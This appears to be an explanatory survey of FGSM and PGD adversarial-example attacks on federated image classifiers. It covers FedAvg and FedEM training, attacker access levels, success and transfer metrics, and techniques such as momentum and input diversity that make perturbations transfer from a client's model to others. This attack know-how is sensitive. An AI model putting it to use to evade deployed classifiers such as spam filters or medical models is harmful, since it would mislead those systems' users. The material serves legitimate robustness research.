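# Gradient sign and projected gradient attacks on federated models: how adversarial examples transfer from clients to the global model

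## Federated training, the two attacks and how success is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. The usual example is phones that jointly improve a keyboard's next-word suggestions, but hospitals can also train a shared tumour classifier without exchanging scans. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They called the owners clients and the machine that coordinates them the server. Each client downloads the current model, trains it on its own examples and sends back the result without ever uploading its data.

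An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In an image, each pixel may change by a few brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. Anyone who has the model's weights can easily compute such an example, and federated learning normally gives the weights to every participant. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, give the example of a jointly trained spam filter. A malicious client adjusts a message until its own copy of the filter lets it through, then sends the message to the other clients. Whether the message gets past their filters depends on how closely those filters resemble the attacker's, which depends on how the clients trained.

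### One round of training

The standard algorithm is FedAvg, short for federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. At the start of round t the server holds the global weights wₜ. It picks a random fraction of the clients and sends wₜ to each of them. Client k, which holds nₖ examples, then runs ordinary stochastic gradient descent from that starting point. It takes a small batch b of its examples, computes the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the weights, and updates

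w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b),

where η is the learning rate. With E passes over the data in batches of size B, this makes E·nₖ/B updates, so a client with 600 examples, five passes and batches of 50 makes 60. The client sends its local model wᵏₜ₊₁ back, and the server takes a weighted average:

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · wᵏₜ₊₁

Here the sum runs over the selected clients, and n is the total number of examples they hold. McMahan and colleagues write the sum over all clients, but *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) writes it over the selected ones, so the shares still add up to one when some clients are not selected. Suppose two clients with 100 and 300 examples finish local training with a certain weight at 0.8 and 0.4. The new global value is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5.

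McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting weights, each on its own 600 images, and averaging their weights produced a network that performed badly. When the two networks shared starting weights, the averaged network had a lower loss on the full training set than either original. FedAvg starts every selected client from the same weights in every round, so the local models stay similar, which helps both training and an attacker.

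How close the clients' models stay to one another depends on their data. Datasets that amount to random draws from one common pool are IID (independent and identically distributed), but real clients' data is usually non-IID. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) groups the differences into those of labels (hospitals that specialise in different diseases), inputs (phones that photograph cities or countryside) and quantity. Long local training on non-IID data moves each client's model towards its own optimum and away from the shared one.

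FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed as a remedy, adds one term to what client k minimises:

hₖ(w) = Fₖ(w) + (μ/2)‖w − wₜ‖²

Fₖ is the average loss on the client's own data, and the new term is a penalty that grows with the squared distance from the global model the client received. For a single weight with wₜ = 1 and a local loss of ½(w − 3)², the client would move the weight to 3 without the penalty, to 2 with μ = 1, and to 1.5 with μ = 3. Setting μ to zero gives FedAvg's objective, though FedProx also lets slow devices return partly finished work. Clients hold different local models before each averaging step, but the server still combines them into one global model. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes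 FedProx as a personalised method.

### When a client's copy is the global model

Just after the server broadcasts the global model, every client that receives it has an identical copy. If training has ended and everyone uses that final broadcast, the attacker and victim run the same network. Kim and colleagues treat FedAvg this way.

Local training moves a client's weights away from the global model's. Xiong and colleagues bound the distance between two clients' weights with a sum that starts at zero at the beginning of a round and adds a term for each local step. A client that attacks with its locally trained weights is therefore using a model close to the global one. If it kept the last broadcast, it can use the global model itself.

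Personalised federated learning makes the gap permanent, because the clients train together but each ends up with its own model, fitted to its own data. Differential privacy can also open a gap. It adds random noise to a model so that nobody can tell from it whether a given record was in the training data. In *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023), clients first clip their weights, scaling them down whenever their norm exceeds a threshold. The server then adds separate noise to the copy it sends each client, so three hospitals receive three slightly different models. In a second paper from the group, *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023), the clients also add noise before uploading.

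A client may also hold the model without being able to read it. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, Li, Gao and Wang (2023) give the example of Google's keyboard, Gboard, whose weights are stored inside an app and encrypted in transit. An attacker would have to break the app or the encryption to read them. Li, Gao and Wang instead assume an attacker who has only some clients' training data and uses it to train a substitute model.

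### One step or many

Unlike ordinary training, which adjusts the weights w, both attacks keep w fixed and change the input x. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L(w, x, y) with respect to x. For each pixel value, this gradient gives the rate at which the loss on the correct label y would rise if that value increased slightly.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses this gradient once:

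x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(w, x, y))

The sign function turns every positive entry into +1 and every negative one into −1, so each pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε, whatever the size of its gradient. This is the best choice when no value may move by more than ε, because a small change δ raises the loss by about Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient at value j. Each term is largest when δⱼ has the sign of gⱼ and size ε.

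The same sum explains why tiny changes do damage. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output shifts by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is 0.96, though no single input changes by more than about 0.03.

A neural network is only roughly linear, and only near x. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

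xᵢ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w, xᵢ, y)))

The projection Π moves a point that has left the allowed region around the original x to the nearest point inside it. If the limit is ε per pixel value, Π clips each value to the interval from x − ε to x + ε. In practice, attackers also clip the result of either attack to the range 0 to 255 so that it is a valid image, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes for FGSM. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point in the allowed region. The same procedure started from the unaltered image is called the Basic Iterative Method, and the first Darzi paper reports a negligible difference between the two at equal numbers of steps.

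If a pixel's red value is 100 on the 0–255 scale and ε = 8, FGSM sets it to 108 whether its gradient is +0.003 or +3. This table shows PGD applied to the same value, using the seven steps of size 2 that Mądry and colleagues used when training on the image benchmark CIFAR-10. PGD starts from the unaltered image here for simplicity, and the gradient signs are invented.

| Step | Sign of gradient | Value after step | Value after projection |
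|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 102 | 102 |
| 2 | + | 104 | 104 |
| 3 | + | 106 | 106 |
| 4 | + | 108 | 108 |
| 5 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 6 | − | 106 | 106 |
| 7 | − | 104 | 104 |

At step 5 the projection pulls the value back to its limit. At step 6 the sign flips, because the rest of the image has changed in the meantime and the loss now rises when this value falls. FGSM, with its single gradient, has no chance to make that correction. (A value that began at 252 could go no higher than 255 under either method.)

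Recomputing the gradient at each step makes PGD stronger than FGSM against the model on which the attacker computes the gradients. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist such attacks. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Each step needs a new gradient, so the twenty-step attack takes roughly twenty times as much computation as FGSM. The step size and step count also have to suit the perturbation budget ε, because an attack that starts from the unaltered image cannot use the whole budget if its steps add up to less than ε.

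Some papers print the FGSM formula with a minus sign. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) does so because its version is targeted, meaning the attacker picks a particular wrong label and lowers the loss on it. Kim and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues study untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as success.

### Two kinds of budget

The limit of ε per value is a bound on the L∞ norm of the perturbation, ‖δ‖∞ = maxⱼ|δⱼ|, which is the largest change to any one value. The common alternative is to bound the L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σⱼδⱼ²), which is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Under an L2 limit, the projection scales down any perturbation longer than ε until its length is ε, instead of clipping each value separately.

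Li, Gao and Wang use an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If every value changes by the full 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74. Any change within the L∞ budget therefore has an L2 norm of at most about 1.74, but a change within that L2 limit can still exceed the L∞ budget. For example, changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 norm of 1, but that value has moved by far more than 8/255.

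Kim and colleagues set an L2 budget of 4.5, about 2.6 times the norm of a change of 8/255 to every value. The budget allows a change of about 0.081 per value, or 21 brightness levels out of 255, if it is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image on the 0-to-1 scale. But their attack takes ten steps of 0.01, so from an unaltered image it can reach the limit only in the last two steps, and only if nearly every value has kept moving in its original direction.

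The effect of an L2 budget also depends on the size of the image. An MNIST image has only 784 values, so an L2 norm of 4.5 spread evenly changes each value by 0.16, twice as much as on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues show MNIST digits perturbed at this norm and remark that the changes could confuse a human. These conversions all assume pixel values from 0 to 1. Many training pipelines normalise images by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, after which an ε of 0.05 no longer means 5% of the brightness range.

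### What the attacker knows, and when it acts

An attacker has white-box access if it knows the target's weights, grey-box access if it knows a related model, and black-box access if it knows neither. Kim and colleagues apply these categories to clients. An insider has white-box access under FedAvg and grey-box access under personalised training. If the clients train separately and share nothing, even an insider has only black-box access. Outsiders have black-box access in every case and must attack through a substitute model.

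Other papers use these terms differently. Xiong and colleagues call their attacker black-box in the threat model and grey-box in the experiments, although it is the same client with the same local model. The black-box attacker in the first Darzi paper may query the target and see its answers, while the one in Li, Gao and Wang's main attack makes no queries. Wang and colleagues use the terms to describe the attacker's power over training. Their black-box attacker can replace only its own data, while their white-box attacker can send the server any model. It is therefore safest to check what the attacker holds rather than rely on the label.

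These are evasion attacks, which change the inputs to a finished model and leave its weights alone. Poisoning corrupts the data or updates from which the model learns. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, warns that people sometimes classify evasion as data poisoning because both manipulate data. The difference matters for defence because a server can inspect incoming updates for signs of poisoning, but a client that trains honestly and computes its perturbations afterwards, on its own machine, sends nothing suspicious. In the cases covered here, the attacker is or has been a participant, although Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list evasion as typically an outsider's attack, which is fair for machine learning in general.

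The term "PGD attack" can refer to either evasion or poisoning. In the literature on federated backdoors, a kind of poisoning that plants a hidden misbehaviour in the shared model, it usually refers to a constraint on the model's weights. Wang and colleagues have the attacker train a corrupted local model and periodically project its weights back onto a ball around the last global model, so that ‖w − wᵢ‖ ≤ δ and the update passes the server's size check. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) uses the term in this sense, and *TrojanDam* (2025) still lists the technique among current backdoor methods. The two meanings do get mixed up. The first Darzi paper cites a 2019 backdoor study by Sun and colleagues as work on black-box PGD attacks, and Wang and colleagues credit what appears to be the same study with suggesting the projection of weights. Readers can tell the two apart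 by the centre of the ball, which is the last global model in these backdoor attacks and an input in evasion papers such as *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023).

### Counting successes

Robust accuracy is the share of adversarial examples that the target still classifies correctly. It is the simplest measure, but it does not distinguish errors caused by the attack from those the model would have made anyway. Comparing it with accuracy on clean inputs addresses this, provided the adversarial examples are made from those same inputs. Kim and colleagues measure clean accuracy on the victim's data and robust accuracy on perturbed versions of the attacker's data, so when those datasets differ, the gap between the two figures is not due only to the attack. Li, Gao and Wang's "transfer accuracy" is robust accuracy on examples computed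 from another model.

Attack success rate, as both Darzi papers define it, is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes:

success rate = (number of inputs whose label after the attack differs from the label before) / (all inputs)

The formula does not use the true label. A prediction that changes from one wrong label to another therefore counts as a success, as does a wrong prediction that the perturbation corrects. A wrong prediction that does not change counts as a failure. The papers' main averages also include all clients, even the attacker, so they combine successes against the attacker's own model with successes against other clients' models. Xiong and colleagues describe success rate differently, as the drop in accuracy.

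Transfer rate is a narrower measure of how often examples that fool the source model also fool the target. Li, Gao and Wang count only the examples that both models classified correctly before the perturbation and that the source model misclassified after it. The transfer rate is the share of those that the target then misclassifies too. The "error transfer rate" in the Darzi papers has the same purpose, but its printed formula includes only the condition on the target, and the condition on the source appears in the text. Neither version measures how often the attack fools the source model, so an attack that does so once in a thousand tries scores 100% if that one example also fools the target.

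Xiong and colleagues also define transferability as the difference between the source model's loss and the target model's loss on the same adversarial example. A smaller difference means better transfer. This definition doesn't count errors, so, read literally, it gives a perfect score to a perturbation that fools neither model.

The measures can give very different results, as a hypothetical example shows. An attacker uses its own model to perturb 100 images. Thirty of the perturbed images fool that model, which had classified the original versions of all 30 correctly. The attacker then passes all 100 perturbed images to a target model that had classified 84 of the originals correctly.

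| Images | Number | Labels changed on target | Target correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled source; target correct before | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| Fooled source; target wrong before | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Did not fool source; target correct before | 59 | 4 | 55 |
| Did not fool source; target wrong before | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 28 | 61 |

The success rate is 28%. The transfer rate is 21 out of 25, or 84%. Robust accuracy is 61%. Accuracy has dropped by 23 points rather than 28 because two of the 28 label changes were corrections and one replaced a wrong label with another wrong label.

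Real results can be similar. On brain scans with meningioma, a type of tumour, the first Darzi paper reports average success rates for PGD of 27.52% with 20 steps and 32.99% with 40, and an error transfer rate of 83.73%. Which figure matters depends on what the attacker can do. A client that holds its own copy of the model can try every image there first and send only those that work. In the invented case, it would send 30 images, and the target would give 22 of them a wrong label that it had not given before.

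## Why a perturbation computed on one model works on another

A client that attacks with its own model can compute the gradient of its own loss, but the damage it does depends on the gradient of the victim's. For a small perturbation δ, the loss of a target model V changes by about

L_V(x + δ) − L_V(x) ≈ Σⱼ δⱼvⱼ,

where vⱼ is V's gradient at input value j. The same sum justifies FGSM, except that the attacker now chooses δ from the gradient a of its own model A. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, build their analysis of transfer on this approximation. If A uses FGSM, then δⱼ = ε · sign(aⱼ). Each input value where the two gradients have the same sign adds ε|vⱼ| to V's loss, and each value where they have opposite signs subtracts ε|vⱼ|.

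Suppose an input has four values, ε is 0.1, client A's gradient is (3, −1, 2, −0.5) and client V's is (2, 1, 1, −1).

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's FGSM step | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | |
| Change in A's loss | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Change in V's loss | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Change against the average gradient | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.475 |

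The best step computed on V itself would raise V's loss by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.50, so A's step achieves 60% of the increase that an attacker with V's weights could. The shortfall comes entirely from the second value, which A's step lowers and V's would raise.

Under an L2 budget the best step points along the gradient itself, and Demontis and colleagues show that the share of V's best rise that A achieves is then the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

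cos(a, v) = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / (‖a‖₂‖v‖₂)

The cosine here is 7.5 / (3.77 × 2.65), or about 0.75. When the gradients are perpendicular, the cosine is zero and A's step has no first-order effect on V's loss. Alignment determines only what share of the possible rise in V's loss A's step achieves. The size of the rise also depends on the length of V's gradient, so a target whose loss barely responds to its inputs is hard to attack from any source model.

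The approximation is exact only where the loss is linear in the input. Logistic regression comes close, because its score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Its loss is curved but always rises as the score moves away from the correct label, so FGSM still finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so the formula is better at predicting which direction raises the loss than how much the loss will rise.

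### Another client or the global model

If the server gives A and V equal weight, and the global model's input gradient is the average of theirs, that gradient is (2.5, 0, 1.5, −0.75). A's step then raises the global loss by 0.475, the most that any step of this size can achieve. The two clients' gradients have opposite signs only for the second value, where A's −1 and V's +1 cancel. A's change to that value lowers V's loss but does not affect the global loss.

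Some of the advantage comes from A making up half of the average. The rise of 0.475 is the mean of 0.65 and 0.30. With forty equally weighted clients, A's gradient would contribute one fortieth of the average, and the rise in the global loss would be close to the mean rise across the other clients.

Suppose each client's gradient is the sum of a part shared by all clients and a part specific to that client, and the specific parts are perpendicular to one another and to the shared part. Averaging many such gradients leaves mostly the shared part. If every pair of clients' gradients has a cosine of 0.5, a client's gradient and the average have a cosine of about √0.5, or 0.71. A client's perturbation is therefore closer to the best possible attack on the global model than to the best possible attack on another client. However, the averaged gradient is also shorter, so the best possible attack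 on the global model is weaker, and better alignment does not guarantee more errors.

All this assumes that averaging the clients' models averages their input gradients, but FedAvg averages their weights. In a linear model, averaging the weights also averages the gradients, because the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the weight vector. In a deep network, this is roughly true while the clients' weights are close together, but it is not guaranteed once they have moved far apart.

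An experiment with separately trained networks is consistent with this argument. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve digit classifiers, each trained from a different random start, in an ensemble. Perturbations computed against the ensemble gave it an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations computed against a single member still gave it an error rate of 87.9%. However, the ensemble pools its members' predictions instead of their weights, and the perturbation budget was large, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

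### Why different models have similar gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the similarity to linearity. They propose that neural networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, and that this classifier changes little when the training sample changes. If so, a perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the target model's gradient and a large enough ε to fool it. To test the idea, they perturbed images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave the images to two simpler models. When both the deep network and a linear softmax classifier made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds to an input's distance from learned centres and is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%.

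Later measurements are evidence against the strong form of this linearity account. Networks built from the common ReLU units are linear within regions of the input space, but their slope can change at the borders between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses significantly more borders than a random direction. FGSM evidently works even though the network is not linear along its path. Transfer requires the models to respond to a perturbation in similar ways, and linearity is only one possible reason for that.

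The models' gradients don't have to match closely either. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool a model. If a fraction α of the largest first-order rise in loss is enough to cause an error, an L2 budget allows up to 1/α² such perturbations (25 for α = 0.2), capped at the number of input values. On MNIST, they found an average of 44 that fooled a fully connected network, about 25 of which also fooled a deeper one. Of about 15 that fooled one convolutional network, only 2 also fooled another.

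Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. On average, an adversarial perturbation crossed the source network's boundary at an L2 norm of 1.64, and the boundary of a second, undefended network lay only 0.32 away in the same direction. An attacker can therefore improve its chances by continuing past the point where its own model first makes a mistake. Demontis and colleagues likewise recommend using the whole budget to make the source model confidently wrong, instead of looking for the smallest change that fools it. But the budget in the MNIST experiments was 5, larger than the 4.5 at which Mądry and colleagues thought that perturbed digits could confuse a person.

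*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) uses the training data to explain why independently trained models have boundaries so close together. It defines a feature as a number f(x) computed from the input x. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation of each input. Useful features that fail the second test are called non-robust. They help classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make them indicate the wrong class. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn some of the same non-robust features.

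In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary images. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it to another class, then labeled it with that class, so a slightly altered image of a dog might be labeled "cat". These labels look wrong to a person, but new networks trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the false classes were chosen at random. When each true class always received the same false one, accuracy was 43.7%, still far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The perturbations must therefore have contained such patterns.

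Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on images that they had perturbed against a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. This result ties transfer to shared features more directly than a comparison of boundaries can. It does not show that every adversarial example works this way, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed examples that neither transfer nor teach a new model anything useful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also questions how separate non-robust features are from more robust ones, arguing that both rely on the same underlying patterns.

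Transfer can fail even between accurate models trained on identical data. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels so that the product of their values was negative in every 3 and positive in every 7. Only the quadratic model could use this product. Both models still had adversarial examples, but those that fooled one no longer fooled the other. Low error and a lack of robustness are therefore not enough for transfer, because the models must also rely on some of the same patterns.

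In October 2025, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* compared perturbing images with perturbing a network's activations. Image perturbations transferred between classifiers, but there was little or no evidence that activation perturbations did, apart from occasional successes at the first layer. Independently trained networks receive the same inputs but encode them differently. Clients under FedAvg have more in common because they start every round from the same weights, so results from independently trained models may understate transfer within a federation.

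The choice of source model matters too. Demontis and colleagues trained models to distinguish 8s from 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 images for the source and the target. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each type of model, mostly by varying regularisation, which penalises complexity during training. The simpler versions were better source models on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the source images. The explanation involves the variance of the source model's loss:

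V(x, y) = E_D[ℓ(y, x, w_D)²] − (E_D[ℓ(y, x, w_D)])²

Here w_D are the weights learned from a dataset D, and the averages are over datasets drawn from the same distribution. If the variance is high, the source model's loss has peaks that depend on its particular training sample. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may not transfer, because the target's loss may have no similar peak. Simpler models have smoother and more stable losses. An attacker who trains a substitute model can choose a simpler architecture, but a client attacking with its FedAvg copy can't, because the server can average only models whose weights have the same shapes.

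### What extra steps cost and where they help

To compute input gradients, FGSM runs one forward and one backward pass through the source model per image, and k-step PGD runs k of each. The extra steps let PGD follow the curvature of the source model's loss. But some of that curvature is specific to the source model, and a perturbation that exploits it has overfitted to that model, much as a model can overfit to its training data.

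Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, gave early evidence that extra steps can reduce transfer. They trained two copies of the image classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with different random initial weights and orders of examples. They then perturbed 1,000 images against the first copy, with a budget of 16 brightness levels. Of the FGSM examples that fooled the first copy, 56% also fooled the second, compared with 46% for twenty steps of the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start). A targeted iterative attack, which aimed for the class that the first copy considered least likely, fooled that copy on more than 99% of images, but only 13% of those examples also fooled the second.

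These rates count only examples that had already fooled the source. On all 1,000 images, the source copy's error rate was 78% under the iterative method and 65% under FGSM, while the second copy's error rates were 51% and 52%, respectively. In this pair, FGSM therefore had an advantage for an attacker who tests examples on its own model and sends only those that work, but almost none for one who sends everything. Kurakin and colleagues suggested overfitting as a possible explanation but did not test it.

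*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) also reports that one step transfers better than four or more, and proposes that gradients computed near the original image transfer better than those computed further away. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), FGSM examples transferred better than those from the iterative method in ten of the twelve pairings of different, normally trained networks, but worse in the other two.

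In a federated attack, PGD's advantage over the gradient sign method should depend on how similar the source model is to the target. If the victim runs an identical copy, a perturbation that fits the source more closely also fits the target more closely, so overfitting does no harm. Between independently trained networks, overfitting to the source makes the perturbation transfer less well. A client's locally trained model and the global model lie between these cases, so PGD's advantage should shrink as the two models become less similar.

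### Momentum and varied inputs

Overfitting turned out to be a weakness of the plain iterative method, and an attacker can reduce it without giving up the extra steps. Dong and colleagues do so by adding momentum, so that each step follows a running sum of gradients instead of the latest one:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL(w, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(w, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here g₀ is zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, stops one large gradient from dominating. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradients at one pixel are +0.4, +0.3 and −0.2 in successive steps. The running sum is 0.4, 0.7 and then 0.5, so the pixel's value still rises at the third step, whereas the plain iterative method would lower it. Momentum smooths out brief changes of direction, which are more likely to be peculiar to the source model.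 With perturbations computed on Inception v3, success against the related network Inception v4 was 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for the plain iterative method and 48.8% with momentum. Adding momentum to the iterative method left success against the source model at 100%.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, vary the image instead. Before computing each gradient, they enlarge the current image with probability one half, choosing a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and filling the remaining space with zeros. Otherwise they leave it unchanged. A perturbation that works only at one exact alignment with the source network's filters gains little under this procedure. Both variants compute one gradient per step, as plain PGD does, and an attacker can combine them.

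Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. For untargeted attacks like those here, they used a budget of 16/255 and, for the iterative methods, ten steps. They computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 and tested them on that network, seven other standard classifiers and five defended systems. Their published averages include the ResNet-50, which favors attacks that overfit to it. When it is excluded, FGSM's lead over the plain iterative method grows from 2.6 to 7 percentage points.

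The table shows these recalculated averages alongside the results Xie and colleagues obtained with Inception v3 as the source model. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Xie: source | Xie: Inception v4 | Wang: source | Wang: mean of 12 other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6 | 23.5 | 49.2 | 28.7 |
| Plain iterative | 99.9 | 14.8 | 99.6 | 21.7 |
| With momentum | 99.9 | 36.6 | 99.9 | 33.1 |
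| With input diversity | 99.9 | 35.5 | | |
| With both | 99.9 | 63.9 | 98.7 | 45.6 |

The attacks rank in the same order in both experiments, which were eight years apart. One step transfers better than many plain steps, but many steps with momentum and varied inputs transfer better than either. The first result still holds, but the lesson drawn from it in 2016, that one-step attacks are the best choice against an unknown model, is out of date.

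Newer methods do much better. The best in this part of the benchmark, OPS, averages 90.4% on the twelve other targets. It combines gradients from many randomly perturbed and transformed versions of the image, so a ten-step OPS attack needs far more than ten gradients. The benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients, so its rankings don't show which attack is best for a given amount of computation. Wang and colleagues also found that the inventors of several later methods had not compared them with older ones that did better.

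The target's architecture also made a large difference. FGSM examples computed on the ResNet-50 succeeded 54.6% of the time against VGG-16, another convolutional network, but only 11.9% of the time against a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Clients under FedAvg all train the same architecture, so they do not get this protection from one another's attacks.

*Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) examined how the source model's training affects transfer. It computed perturbations on a range of ImageNet classifiers, some trained normally and some adversarially, and tested them on the others. Perturbations from adversarially trained models were more effective overall. Adversarially trained targets resisted perturbations from normally trained models but were surprisingly vulnerable to those from other adversarially trained models. If every client in a federation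 used adversarial training, each would hold a source model whose perturbations are more effective against other models.

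## Forty clients with shared, separate or personalised models

Clients that train together may hold much more similar models than the independently trained networks used in most transfer experiments. Kim and colleagues tested how much this similarity helps an attacker by training 40 clients in three ways. Under FedAvg, all clients end up with the same global model. Under local training, each client trains alone on its own data. Under FedEM, a form of personalised federated learning, the clients share several models and each combines them in its own proportions.

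The 2023 AISTATS version of the study covers CIFAR-10, the celebrity photographs of CelebA and the Fake News dataset. An earlier preprint, *pFedDef* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), reports different numbers for CIFAR-10, which change one of the main conclusions.

The preprint makes the clients' data non-IID by assigning labels at random to three underlying distributions and dividing each distribution's images unevenly among the clients. Every client trains MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier. After training, each client perturbs its own test images with ten steps of PGD against its own model and sends the perturbed images to the other clients.

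### Shared components and private weights

Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions*, designed FedEM for clients whose data comes from the same few sources in different proportions. The clients jointly train M networks, called components, one for each presumed source. Client c then classifies an input with a weighted average of the components' predictions:

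hᶜ(x) = Σₘ πᶜₘ · hₘ(x)

The weights πᶜₘ add up to one and differ from client to client. Suppose three components give an image probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of showing a cat. Client A's weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) give a combined probability of 0.77, and client V's weights (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) give 0.39.

In each round, the server sends all the components to the clients. A client first estimates how likely each of its examples is to have come from each source:

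qₘ ∝ πᶜₘ · exp(−ℓ(hₘ(x), y))

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the exponential is the probability component m gives the correct label. If the image is a cat, A's three values are proportional to 0.63, 0.12 and 0.02, so A attributes the image to the first source with about 82% probability. The client averages these probabilities over all its examples to get its new weights. It then trains every component on its data, weighting each example by qₘ, and uploads the trained components. The server averages each component separately, as FedAvg does with its single model. Kim and colleagues use M = 3, which takes roughly three times the computation and communication of FedAvg.

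The server sends every component to every client, but the mixture weights never leave the client, so these weights are all that a malicious client doesn't know about its victim's model. With three components, only two numbers are missing, because the weights sum to one. The term "grey-box" therefore understates this attacker's access, although the attacker in the main experiment uses only its own mixture.

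### Insiders and outsiders

Insiders attack with their own models, and outsiders attack with a substitute. In the preprint, the substitute is a CIFAR-10 model that Kim and colleagues trained separately on data with a different distribution. The table gives the published CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Insider's access | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy against insiders | Robust accuracy against outsiders |
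|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | White-box | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| FedEM | Grey-box | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Local | Black-box | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

FedAvg's zero accuracy against insiders is unsurprising, since their perturbations don't have to transfer. Outsiders had no copy of the global model but still reduced its accuracy from 0.93 to 0.02, so on these figures keeping the weights secret would have given almost no protection. The preprint reports a larger gap between the two, with FedAvg's accuracy at 0.15 against outsiders and 0.00 against insiders.

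FedEM clients were also more vulnerable to insiders, with robust accuracy 8 points lower than against outsiders (13 points in the preprint). For locally trained clients, the table shows a 5-point gap in the same direction, even though both kinds of attacker have black-box access. The preprint has a 2-point gap in the opposite direction (0.38 against insiders and 0.36 against outsiders), so the difference may be noise.

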